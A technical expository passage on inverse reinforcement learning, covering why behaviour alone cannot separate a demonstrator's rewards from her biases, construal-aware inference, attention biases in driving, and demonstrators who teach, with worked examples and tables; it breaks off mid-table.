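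Adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward, turns any pair into its perverse counterpart. Whether those signs make the rational pair slightly simpler depends on the language used to describe the pairs. Control engineers often describe the same problem as minimising a cost function, and in a language built around minimising, the perverse pair could have the shorter description.

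Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for real people the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair must specify the size of this bias for every product, and the sizes of all other biases. The degenerate pairs need none of this information; the greedy pair, for instance, implies that she never makes a mistake.

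Armstrong and Mindermann think that separating a demonstrator's biases from her preferences requires choices that her behaviour doesn't settle, because people disagree about where the line is. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A pair of planner and reward function that matches someone's judgement of what is rational therefore contains information about that person as well as about the demonstrator.

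If this is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. Under a prior that halves the probability for each additional bit, a correct pair 100 bits longer than a degenerate one starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely.

### What the theorem covers

The observer in these proofs knows the demonstrator's policy and environment perfectly, so more data of the same kind can't help. The environment has finitely many actions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The policy is deterministic, although the setting can simulate randomness and memory.

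Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that the perverse twin is about as simple as the original. They only conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex, partly because people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the correct pair were among the simplest, an explanation that reverses everything the demonstrator wants would be about as simple.

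The result depends on the programming language in which the observer measures length. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as reversing a sign or picking the action with the highest reward. Defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem, but the special language would be of little help in finding the correct pair, since its designer would already have to know it.

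Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time penalizes the greedy pair, which has to recompute her policy for each possible action, but not the indifferent pair. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could get around this by combining an indifferent planner in half of the states with a greedy one in the other half.

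### Replies to the theorem

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often reach the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that statements about what is cannot imply anything about what ought to be without a further premise.

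A very weak normative assumption can be enough to rule out the perverse planner. If we know that the demonstrator dislikes being burned, and we see her pull her hand away from a hot stove, she can't be perverse in that task. If she also plans in the same way in every task, she isn't perverse in any of them. But we can't learn that she dislikes burns from her behaviour alone.

Another reply is that biases may be sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. An observer could then look for the planner that makes the best use of limited resources in the conditions in which human minds evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this could in theory provide a prior over planners, but think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selects for, which they consider certainly false.

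The observer could also examine how the demonstrator makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong poker hand against Bob, who can beat her only if he has the other two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe that Bob probably lacks the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he has them. These two goals are exact opposites in this hand. If the observer could read the procedure Alice follows, they could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

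This would be new evidence, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the observer needs to know that the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and a brain has no such labels. We could also watch Alice play a hand after seeing Bob's cards, which in practice would probably settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who draws this conclusion has already made many normative assumptions, for instance that she isn't perverse.

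The same assumptions matter when someone tries to influence the demonstrator. Suppose a manipulative advert persuades her to buy something. Her purchase is consistent with a rational planner and a new liking for the product, but also with her old tastes and a planner that the advert has overridden. An advertising program that assumes she plans rationally will infer that it has helped her.

### A planner model that is nearly right

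An observer who has to assume a planner will never get it exactly right, so we need to know how much a small mistake matters. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an observer who assumes one planner when the demonstrator uses another. They count the inferred reward as close enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Their stricter test requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

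The model that assumes an optimal demonstrator is highly sensitive to errors about how she plans. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates at least moderate errors of this kind. The model of a noisy demonstrator with an entropy bonus falls between the two, perhaps because λ also determines how much she values having options later. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition rules. A later analysis by the same researchers found that even slight mistakes about either can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

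For example, suppose a company offers its workers an unpleasant training course only once. Those who take it earn 1 more every month from then on. All the workers have the same preferences, a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and a noise level of λ = 1. Of these workers, 27 per cent take the course.

The pay rise is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99 to them now. Since log(27/73) is about −1, taking the course must be worth 1 less than skipping it, so the course itself costs them 100. The table shows what observers with different mistaken assumptions would infer from the same 27 per cent. The last column gives the best choice given the inferred cost and the correct discount factor and transition rules.

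| What the observer assumes | Inferred cost of the course | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | Skip it, by 1 |
| λ is 2 | 101 | Skip it, by 2 |
| The workers never make mistakes | 99 | Either |
| The discount factor is 0.98 | 50 | Take it, by 49 |
| The pay rise follows only 95 per cent of the time | 95.05 | Take it, by 3.95 |

An observer who assumes twice the true noise level overestimates how much the workers dislike the course, but still correctly infers that they would rather skip it. An observer who assumes the workers choose optimally can explain why they make both choices only by concluding that the two options are equally good. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor halves the inferred cost, and anyone who relied on that result would sign everyone up for a course that is bad for them.

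The observer can't detect the mistake from how well the model fits the data. With a discount factor of 0.98, the pay rise is worth 49 and the course costs 50, which again predicts that 27 per cent will take the course. The errors in the discount factor and the inferred cost cancel as long as the observer keeps using the wrong factor in the same situation. They stop cancelling when the company offers a bonus that lasts only a year, or when another program uses the inferred cost with the correct factor.

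Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily. For human demonstrators, there may be no correct value. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 when the 30 days are up. No constant discount factor produces that switch. Psychologists usually describe it with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a one-day delay matters more the sooner it comes.

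A bias can also help an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards of different sizes and a hole that makes going for either risky. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimistic person goes for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is optimistic learns her preference. An observer who thinks she is rational will also conclude, wrongly, that the reward was worth the risk.

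### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming any particular bias. They used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network's internal settings determine how it plans. If the reward is known, training can adjust these settings until the network behaves like the demonstrator, and if the settings are known, training can adjust the reward instead.

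Adjusting the planner and the rewards together raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They first assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, but this doesn't rule out the perverse twin, which is just as consistent. They then compare two ways of ruling it out. In the first, they give the network some tasks in which the demonstrator's reward is known, so that it can learn how she plans and apply this to the remaining tasks. In the second, they assume that she is close to optimal, train the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

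They tested both methods on 12 simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased:

- The *naive* one discounted hyperbolically. It planned to walk past a small reward on the way to a large one, and then stopped at the small one.
- The *sophisticated* one also discounted hyperbolically but foresaw the temptation, and took a longer and more dangerous route around it.
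- The *myopic* one planned only a few steps ahead.
- The *overconfident* one underestimated the chance of slipping sideways.
- The *underconfident* one overestimated that chance.

The other six were noisy versions of these. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards also received the reward for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward a perfect planner collects when it follows the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

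| Method | Average for the six demonstrators without noise | Average for the six with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner started as optimal, then adjusted with the rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 3% | 3% |
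| Exact planner that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

The two learning methods did well in both groups, whereas each fixed assumption did badly in one. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98 per cent, the method that used known rewards scored 87 per cent, and the one that started from an optimal planner scored 89 per cent. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

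That conclusion seems too pessimistic for an observer who doesn't know whether the demonstrator is noisy. The exact planner did best when its assumption was right, but its score fell to 9 per cent for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator. Shah and colleagues didn't test an exact planner that allowed for noise, which might have beaten everything else. It is also rather easy to score well on demonstrators without noise. Shah and colleagues suspect that an observer who assumes optimality does well there because even a biased demonstrator usually ends up at the best square. Knowing where that square is may be enough for a near-perfect score, whatever the observer believes about the rest of the map.

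Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves. For the optimal demonstrator, learning from scratch predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, more than any other method. The same method with an optimal starting point predicted 64 per cent. Yet the reward inferred by learning from scratch was almost useless, as its row in the table shows, even though the method had learned from thousands of different grids.

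Both sources of outside information would be harder to obtain for human demonstrators. Someone would have to know the true rewards in thousands of tasks, or correctly assume that people are close to optimal in the tasks that matter. Shah and colleagues also point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from one kind of task may not apply to another.

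### Separating beliefs from preferences

Economists have worked on a narrower version of this problem. They usually assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, and ask whether a surprising choice comes from an unusual preference or an unusual belief.

In the training course example, the workers' behaviour doesn't determine both their beliefs and the cost of the course. If they think the pay rise will follow with probability q, then 99q minus the cost must equal −1. The cost is therefore 100 if they are sure of the pay rise, and 50.5 if they think it is as likely as not. In the three-room example, a noisy demonstrator's policy gives six independent numbers, but her rewards for each room and action, her beliefs about where each action leads and her discount factor add up to 28 unknowns.

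The most common solution is *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer counts how often workers got the pay rise after the course and assumes they knew this figure when they decided whether to take it. The outside information is the record of what followed each action, plus the assumption that the demonstrators' beliefs agree with it. Rawat and Rust point out that many modern IRL methods make the same assumption without stating it. These methods use recorded transitions directly, without modeling beliefs, and so treat what happened as what people expected.

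This assumption is doubtful in some settings. Rawat and Rust cite laboratory experiments in which subjects chose badly because their beliefs were inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

If the reward is known, the observer can infer the demonstrator's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, they could infer from each player's serves how that player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. They argue that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. This works because hardly anyone doubts that a professional tennis player wants to win. Using the same method for the training course would require knowing how unpleasant the course is.

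Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that, under rational expectations, an observer can identify the discount factor from behaviour if they can restrict the form of the reward. They add that relatively little work in either field deals with people who can't optimise well, or tries to distinguish poor optimisation from mistaken beliefs.

Economists can test their assumptions by checking the predictions they lead to. In Todd and Wolpin (2006), a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. A wrong discount factor or a wrong belief could easily have spoiled that prediction, so its accuracy is evidence for the model. But it isn't evidence against the model's perverse twin, which makes the same predictions for both groups. The twin of the Danish car model would also predict the same purchases and tax revenue after a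 reform as the original, but it would imply that the reform harms the citizens who benefit according to the original.

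## A demonstrator who overlooks part of the environment

Alice wants a cup of coffee. A bakery sells excellent coffee and her favourite pastry. A fast-food shop sells decent but overpriced coffee, and she would have to queue. She would much rather go to the bakery, but it is in a courtyard that she can only reach by going through one of the surrounding buildings. Some of these buildings are unlocked, but Alice doesn't realise this, so she decides she can't get to the bakery and goes to the fast-food shop.

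*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) presents this case. A standard observer knows that the buildings are unlocked and assumes that Alice knows it too. The observer therefore thinks she chose not to go to the bakery, and concludes that she prefers fast food. The error comes from assuming rational expectations, meaning that Alice's beliefs match the facts, when they don't.

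Alice plans perfectly well with the city as she sees it, but her construal, the simplified version of the environment that she plans with, is mistaken.

### Inferring the reward and the construal together

A standard Bayesian observer asks how probable Alice's path is under each reward function R, given the true transition rules T. Rane and colleagues add a second unknown, T̃, which stands for the transition rules as she construes them:

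P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The first factor on the right is the product, over all the steps of the path, of the probability that a noisy demonstrator who wants R and plans with T̃ would take that step. The second is the prior. To infer what she wants, the observer sums the results over all the construals. This problem is much narrower than inferring an arbitrary planner, because the observer still assumes that she plans well with whatever she has noticed.

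A small calculation shows the effect of the extra unknown. Suppose that if Alice thinks she can reach both shops, she chooses her preferred one 95 per cent of the time, and if she thinks the bakery is out of reach, she always goes to the fast-food shop. The observer starts with four equally likely explanations. On the first trip, the courtyard is closed and Alice goes to the fast-food shop. The city then opens a street into the courtyard, and on the second trip she goes to the bakery.

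| Explanation | Chance of fast food, courtyard closed | Chance of bakery, street open | Probability after first trip | Probability after both trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the doors | 5% | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Prefers the bakery, overlooks the doors | 100% | 95% | 33% | 87% |
| Prefers fast food, knows about the doors | 95% | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Prefers fast food, overlooks the doors | 100% | 5% | 33% | 5% |

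The standard observer considers only the two explanations in which the demonstrator knows about the doors, and after the first trip is 95 per cent sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who also considers construals in which she overlooks part of the environment is only 65 per cent sure, because the added construals make her behaviour more ambiguous.

Seeing Alice repeat the trip makes the second observer even less sure which shop she prefers. After 100 trips to the fast-food shop, the two preferences are about equally likely. Someone who knew about the doors and preferred fast food would have gone to the bakery by mistake about five times, so the observer can be almost certain that Alice overlooks the doors. But if she does, she would go to the fast-food shop whichever shop she preferred.

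With the street open, she can reach the bakery whether or not she knows about the doors, so her choice of shop reflects her preference. After that one trip, the second observer is 91 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery. The standard observer has seen one trip to each shop and is back at 50 per cent. If she then makes another trip with the street closed, the standard observer again becomes 95 per cent sure that she prefers fast food, while the second observer stays at 91 per cent for the bakery.

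The calculation assumes that her tastes and her construal stay the same. It also gives every construal the same prior probability. With a theory of what people tend to overlook, the observer could choose a better prior.

### Which details people leave out

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose such a theory, which they call *value-guided construal*. Thinking about every detail of a problem takes effort, so people should plan with only those details that improve the plan enough to be worth it. A construal c is a set of causes and effects, such as "this wall will stop me". Its value is

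value of c = U(plan made with c) − (number of causes and effects in c)

where U is the reward that the plan earns in the real environment, including the parts that c leaves out. The probability that a person uses c is proportional to exp(value of c / α), where a smaller α means that she chooses the best construal more reliably.

For example, suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 and that each wall included in the construal subtracts 1 from the total. Wall A blocks the direct route to a goal, which would take 10 steps, and the way round takes 14. Wall B is nowhere near either route. Someone who leaves out A plans to walk straight through it and gets stuck. Someone who includes only A gets −14 − 1 = −15, and someone who includes both walls gets −14 − 2 = −16. The best construal therefore includes A and leaves out B.

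Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a computer screen. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include.

Because people might just remember whatever they passed, the next mazes contained obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best path. The obstacles disappeared once people started moving, and participants afterwards had to pick which of two positions an obstacle had been in. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

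Two control groups answered the same memory questions without having planned anything. One group looked at the mazes for as long as the original participants had, but did an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of crumbs along an original participant's path. Their answers didn't fully account for the original results. In another version, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which ones they chose to reveal. Ho and colleagues also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including distance from the path and the by-products of ordinary search. On each of nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the combined model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

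This is good evidence that people plan with only part of a maze, but weaker evidence that they select that part by weighing its value. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, object that finding the true value of a construal requires working out what would happen in the full environment. Doing this for many construals takes more effort than including everything from the start. Ho and colleagues say that their calculation gives the ideal result and isn't meant to describe the mental process, so the objection shows that their account is incomplete more than it refutes it.

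Chen and colleagues suggest that people imagine walking a route, look just ahead of the imagined position, and add an obstacle only when they are about to hit it. They reanalysed the same nine experiments. In the two where people uncovered hidden obstacles, their model's predictions correlated with what people did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In a memory experiment the two models did almost equally well, at 0.95 and 0.93.

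An obstacle's position on the screen also affects people's awareness of it. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025) found that people were more aware of an obstacle when they were also aware of its nearest neighbours, which value-guided construal doesn't predict. The effect varied a lot between people. It also appeared when participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, so an observer could not have detected it from their gaze.

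#### What an oversight says about preferences

These theories differ on what Alice's oversight reveals. If her construal is value-guided, she should notice the unlocked doors whenever the bakery is worth more to her than the effort of considering them, so overlooking them suggests that she doesn't care much about the bakery.

Suppose the observer believes that 20 per cent of people who prefer the bakery would overlook the doors, compared with 80 per cent of people who prefer fast food. After the first trip, the probability that she prefers fast food is 80 per cent instead of 65. After the second trip, when the street is open and she goes to the bakery, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 82 per cent instead of 91. The second trip still reverses the observer's conclusion, but the prior affects how confident the observer is in the new one.

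According to Chen and colleagues, what she notices depends partly on which route she happens to imagine first, so the observer could infer less about her tastes from her oversight. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) give another reason for caution in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, where they argue that people avoid the effort of switching between simplifications as well as that of representing details. Someone used to treating every building as an obstacle may keep doing so even when a second look would get her much better coffee.

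### A limit on the loss

How much can an observer lose by ignoring construals? Rane and colleagues compare two learned policies. One comes from an observer who estimates the demonstrator's construal, and the other from an observer who assumes that she knows the true transition rules. Both policies then operate in the real environment and earn the true reward. The difference between their values is at most

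[γ × R_max / (1 − γ)²] × D.

R_max is the largest reward or penalty, ignoring its sign. D measures how wrong the construal is. Each state and action has a total error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and construed probabilities of every next state. D is the largest of these totals. If her only mistake is to think a path never makes people slip, when it does 10 per cent of the time, D is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If she thinks an open door is locked, D is 2, the largest possible value.

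The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because errors build up in two ways. A wrong belief about one step changes where a person is at every later step, and each later step spent in the wrong place changes the reward. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 90 × D.

For an overlooked door, the formula gives 180. But every policy in this environment earns between −10 and 10, so two policies can never differ by more than 20, and the formula guarantees nothing in Alice's case. It is also only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean the loss will be large. It is more useful for small errors, such as a slightly wrong estimate of the chance of slipping.

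Rane and colleagues take the formula from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which proves it for a demonstrator who acts in a different environment from the learner, such as a driver with a different car. Alice acts in the real city, but with a plan made for an imaginary one. This is equivalent to acting in the imaginary city, because her plan never takes her up to the doors.

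An example from Viano and colleagues shows how the loss arises. An expert tries to reach a good state, worth 1 per step, but has a small probability of slipping into a bad one, worth −1 per step. She stays permanently in whichever state she reaches. The learner never slips, but it tries to visit each state as often as the expert did, so it sometimes goes to the bad state on purpose. If the expert slips 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.9, the learner loses 1.8, while the formula gives a limit of 18. Viano and colleagues call this limit tight, and the loss in this example does grow in proportion to D, but it is only a tenth of the limit.

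They also propose a remedy for an observer who doesn't know what the demonstrator got wrong. The learner trains against an imaginary opponent who sometimes takes over and makes the worst available move. In their tests on grids, this did better than a standard method as the mismatch grew and sometimes slightly worse when it was small. But guarding against a mismatch of D requires the opponent to take over with probability D/2. For an overlooked door that probability is 1, so the opponent would make every move and the remedy would not help someone trying to understand Alice.

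### Mazes with hidden shortcuts

Rane and colleagues tested their joint inference in mazes that work like Alice's city. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue 3-by-3 blocks of squares. Most squares in a block are dark and impassable, but some blocks have light-blue *notches* that people can walk through. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths had used similar mazes to study how people get stuck in one way of seeing a problem.

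Four simulated demonstrators, one for each combination of preferred goal and awareness of the notches, each walked through three mazes. The hard case is the demonstrator who prefers pink but treats every block as solid. She can reach pink in only one of the three mazes, so she goes to yellow in the other two.

In that case, the standard observer was very confident that she preferred yellow, while the joint observer correctly inferred that she preferred pink. The observers did about equally well for the two demonstrators who used the notches. The calculation for Alice showed the same pattern. After two trips with the courtyard closed and one with the street open, the standard observer was 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

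Rane and colleagues then asked 100 people to make the same inferences. Each participant watched replays of the four demonstrators' paths. For each demonstrator, they judged two statements true or false: that she realised she could walk through notches, and that she preferred pink to yellow.

| Demonstrator | Participants who got her preference right |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, uses notches | 99% |
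| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 70% |
| Prefers yellow, uses notches | 98% |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 98% |

The participants' average judgements of preference had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint observer's and 0.76 with the standard observer's, but each figure rests on just four points, one per demonstrator. The hard case is better evidence, because 70 per cent of participants got the right answer where the standard observer gave the wrong answer with high confidence. Still, the other 30 per cent made the same mistake as the standard observer.

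The instructions also helped participants by telling them that each person always picks her favourite goal if she thinks she can reach it, and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. So the experiment shows that most people can reason about another person's construal when they are told what that person might have missed, but it doesn't show how often they would think of this themselves.

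Rane and colleagues gave the joint observer the same advantage by specifying that notches were the only thing a demonstrator might overlook. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that such a simple list would not be enough. The method can't consider an oversight that isn't on the list. An observer that considers only overlooked notches will misread a demonstrator who is colour-blind and can't tell the goals apart.

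### Inferring attention when the goal is known

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward and wants to find out what she tends to notice. This assumption makes sense for driving, since most people want to arrive without a crash. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may not.

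Their model starts from value-guided construal and adds a term for habits. At the start of a trip, the driver picks a set C of objects to pay attention to, with probability proportional to

exp(value of C + Σ λᵢ × number of objects of type i in C).

A positive λ for ice means she tends to notice ice even when it doesn't matter, and a negative λ means she tends to ignore it. She then drives optimally as if the objects in C were the only ones there. The observer doesn't see C, so for each possible C, the observer works out how probable her driving would be, weights this by the probability that she would pick C, and adds up the results. The estimate is the set of λ values that makes her driving most probable.

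Banerjee and colleagues first tried this in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The driver receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty itself but makes the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. In one layout, an ideal driver avoids both ice patches. A driver with a λ of −10 for ice crosses the first patch but not the second, and one with a λ of −100 crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

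They simulated 1,000 drivers with random λ values between −50 and 50 and recorded 125 trips by each, five in each of 25 layouts. The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well but the bias for parked cars poorly.

This is because overlooking a parked car can be disastrous. If a driver overlooks one directly in her path, she loses 100 in the crash and misses the 100 for reaching the goal. Noticing it is therefore worth about 200, minus 1 for the effort, so the log-odds that she notices it are 199 + λ. That is at least 149 for any λ in the tested range, so all the drivers see the car and behave alike. Noticing a cone saves her at most 10, so the log-odds are at most 9 + λ. A λ of −10 is enough to make her miss the cone 73 per cent of the time, and the observer can see her drive into it.

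#### Could a different reward explain the same driving?

In the bakery case, a standard observer can explain Alice's trips to the fast-food shop with the wrong reward. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a case where the observer can't do this. They took a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice and recorded 100 trips through one layout. They gave a standard IRL method the true rewards and let it add one bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. The method could also adjust the discount factor and two kinds of noise.

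The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A poor fit like this is useful because it is a sign that something is wrong with the model, and Alice's observer never gets such a sign.

But the comparison allowed only two extra rewards. Rawat and Rust's log-probability reward would have matched how often the driver took each action. So the experiment shows that a few simple bonuses can't replace inattention as an explanation of the driver's behavior, although a sufficiently complicated reward still could.

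#### Scenes from real roads

Each extra object doubles the number of possible construals, so considering them all quickly becomes impractical. With 15 other vehicles on the road, a driver might be attending to any of 32,768 sets of vehicles, and planning a separate route for each set would take too long.

When they moved to a realistic simulator, Banerjee and colleagues dealt with this by using a single driving program, already trained to drive well, and hiding vehicles from it to simulate inattention. They also assumed that each driver attends to only one other vehicle at a time, which reduces the 32,768 sets to 15. In one motorway scene, the program drove almost normally when it could see only the car ahead that it needed to overtake. When it could see only a car behind, it drove straight for its destination and crashed.

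They chose ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, in which the driver had to merge, change lanes or give way. The three biases concerned where another vehicle was relative to the driver's heading, how far its heading differed from hers, and whether it was getting closer. They simulated 215 drivers and recorded 80 nine-second trips for each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The method recovered all three biases reliably, but with less than 12 minutes of data the estimates had not settled.

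The roads and surrounding traffic were real, but a program generated each driver's behaviour. The observer used the same program to interpret that behaviour, so its model of planning was exactly right. Real drivers have other biases, and they shift their attention during a trip, for instance when a child steps into the road. The model instead fixes the construal at the start. Banerjee and colleagues list these as limitations and say the next step is to test the method on people.

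They also leave for later the case where both the reward and the demonstrator's attention are unknown. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not have seen it, or she may have seen it and risked a slip to save time. To tell these explanations apart, the observer needs a road where she can't miss the ice, just as Alice's observer needed a street where the doors didn't matter.

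## Demonstrators who are asked to teach

Someone cooking chicken washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If she is showing a beginner how to cook, she may wash them slowly and in full view, so that the beginner notices that raw meat shouldn't touch the other food. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Showing versus Doing* to distinguish showing a task from merely doing it. IRL methods typically assume that the demonstrator is only doing the task and reveals her reward as a by-product.

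Demonstrators who know they are teaching can choose behaviour that is easier to interpret, and observers who know they are being taught may infer more from it. Ho and various colleagues have tested these two forms of framing separately.

### A detour that teaches

A caretaker walks from a storeroom to the exit while a trainee watches. She gains 10 for reaching the exit and loses 1 for each step. The bare corridor takes 4 steps and the carpeted one takes 5. The trainee knows all this, but not whether the carpet has to stay clean. If it does, she loses another 3 for walking on it.

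Suppose she is simply leaving, and chooses between the two routes as a noisy demonstrator with λ = 1. She will probably take the bare corridor whether or not the carpet has to stay clean. A trainee who started with even odds and sees her take it is 57 per cent sure that the carpet has to stay clean, so he has learned very little.

The carpeted corridor is one step longer. But if she takes it, the trainee becomes 94 per cent sure that the carpet is harmless, because someone who had to keep it clean would hardly ever walk on it. She should therefore take the detour if she wants him to know this.

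Ho and colleagues turn this reasoning into a model with three stages. The first is a noisy demonstrator who is only doing the task, and who gives demonstration j with probability P_doing(j | R) if her reward is R. The second is an observer who applies Bayes' rule to what he sees:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

The third is a teacher who prefers demonstrations that would lead this observer to the right reward:

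P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α, where the sum runs over all possible demonstrations j′.

A larger α means that she picks the most informative demonstration more reliably. With α = 2, the caretaker behaves as follows.

| | Carpet is harmless | Carpet has to stay clean |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, bare corridor | 6 | 6 |
| Total reward, carpeted corridor | 5 | 2 |
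| Chance that she takes the carpet when just leaving | 27% | 2% |
| Chance that she takes the carpet when teaching | 83% | 1% |

If all rewards are equally likely at the start, we can rewrite the observer's belief to show what the teacher is looking for:

P_observing(R | j) = 1 / [1 + Σ P_doing(j | R′) / P_doing(j | R)], where the sum runs over the rival rewards R′.

The belief is strongest when the ratios are small, so the teacher looks for behaviour that is reasonably likely under her own reward and very unlikely under the rivals. For the harmless carpet, the ratio is 1.34 for the bare corridor and 0.07 for the detour. Someone who doesn't mind the carpet is less likely to take the detour than the corridor, but the detour is far less likely still under the rival reward.

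For a noisy caretaker, teaching mainly saves time. The trainee would eventually learn the same thing from her ordinary walks, about five of which give as much evidence on average as one detour. An optimal caretaker who was just leaving would never take the carpet, so the trainee could not learn this from any number of her ordinary walks. He could learn it from one deliberate detour if he allows for a little noise. If he assumes that she always takes the best route, the detour is inconsistent with both rewards.

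Teaching can't separate two rewards if each demonstration is as likely under one as under the other, as with the rewards of the two noisy demonstrators in rooms A and B. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every demonstration, so the demonstrator would have to teach in another environment.

### What people do when they show

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them, and the partner didn't know where the goal was.

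One goal lay up and to the right of the start, and another lay in the lower right corner. A participant heading for the upper goal could go right and then up, or up and then right. The model favours going up first, because moving right along the bottom also fits the lower goal.

Each participant attempted each goal three times. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the more revealing path on an average of 1.82 attempts, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. Both groups ended at the goal, so anyone who watched to the end could identify it, but people who were showing still tried to make it clear on the way.

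The model predicted no difference for the lower right goal, but people who were showing swerved more often on the way there, on 0.83 attempts compared with 0.26. After seeing the data, Ho and colleagues guessed that people swerved to signal that they were now heading directly for the goal.

The second experiment is closer to the carpet problem. The grid had a yellow goal worth 10 points, white tiles that were always safe, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these three colours could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants first practised with all eight. The instructions then told everyone which colours were safe, and everyone earned money for their own points. Participants in the showing group also learned that an observer would watch them and then apply what the observer had learned to a different grid, and that the observer's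 points would count towards the participant's bonus.

| Average for each group | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
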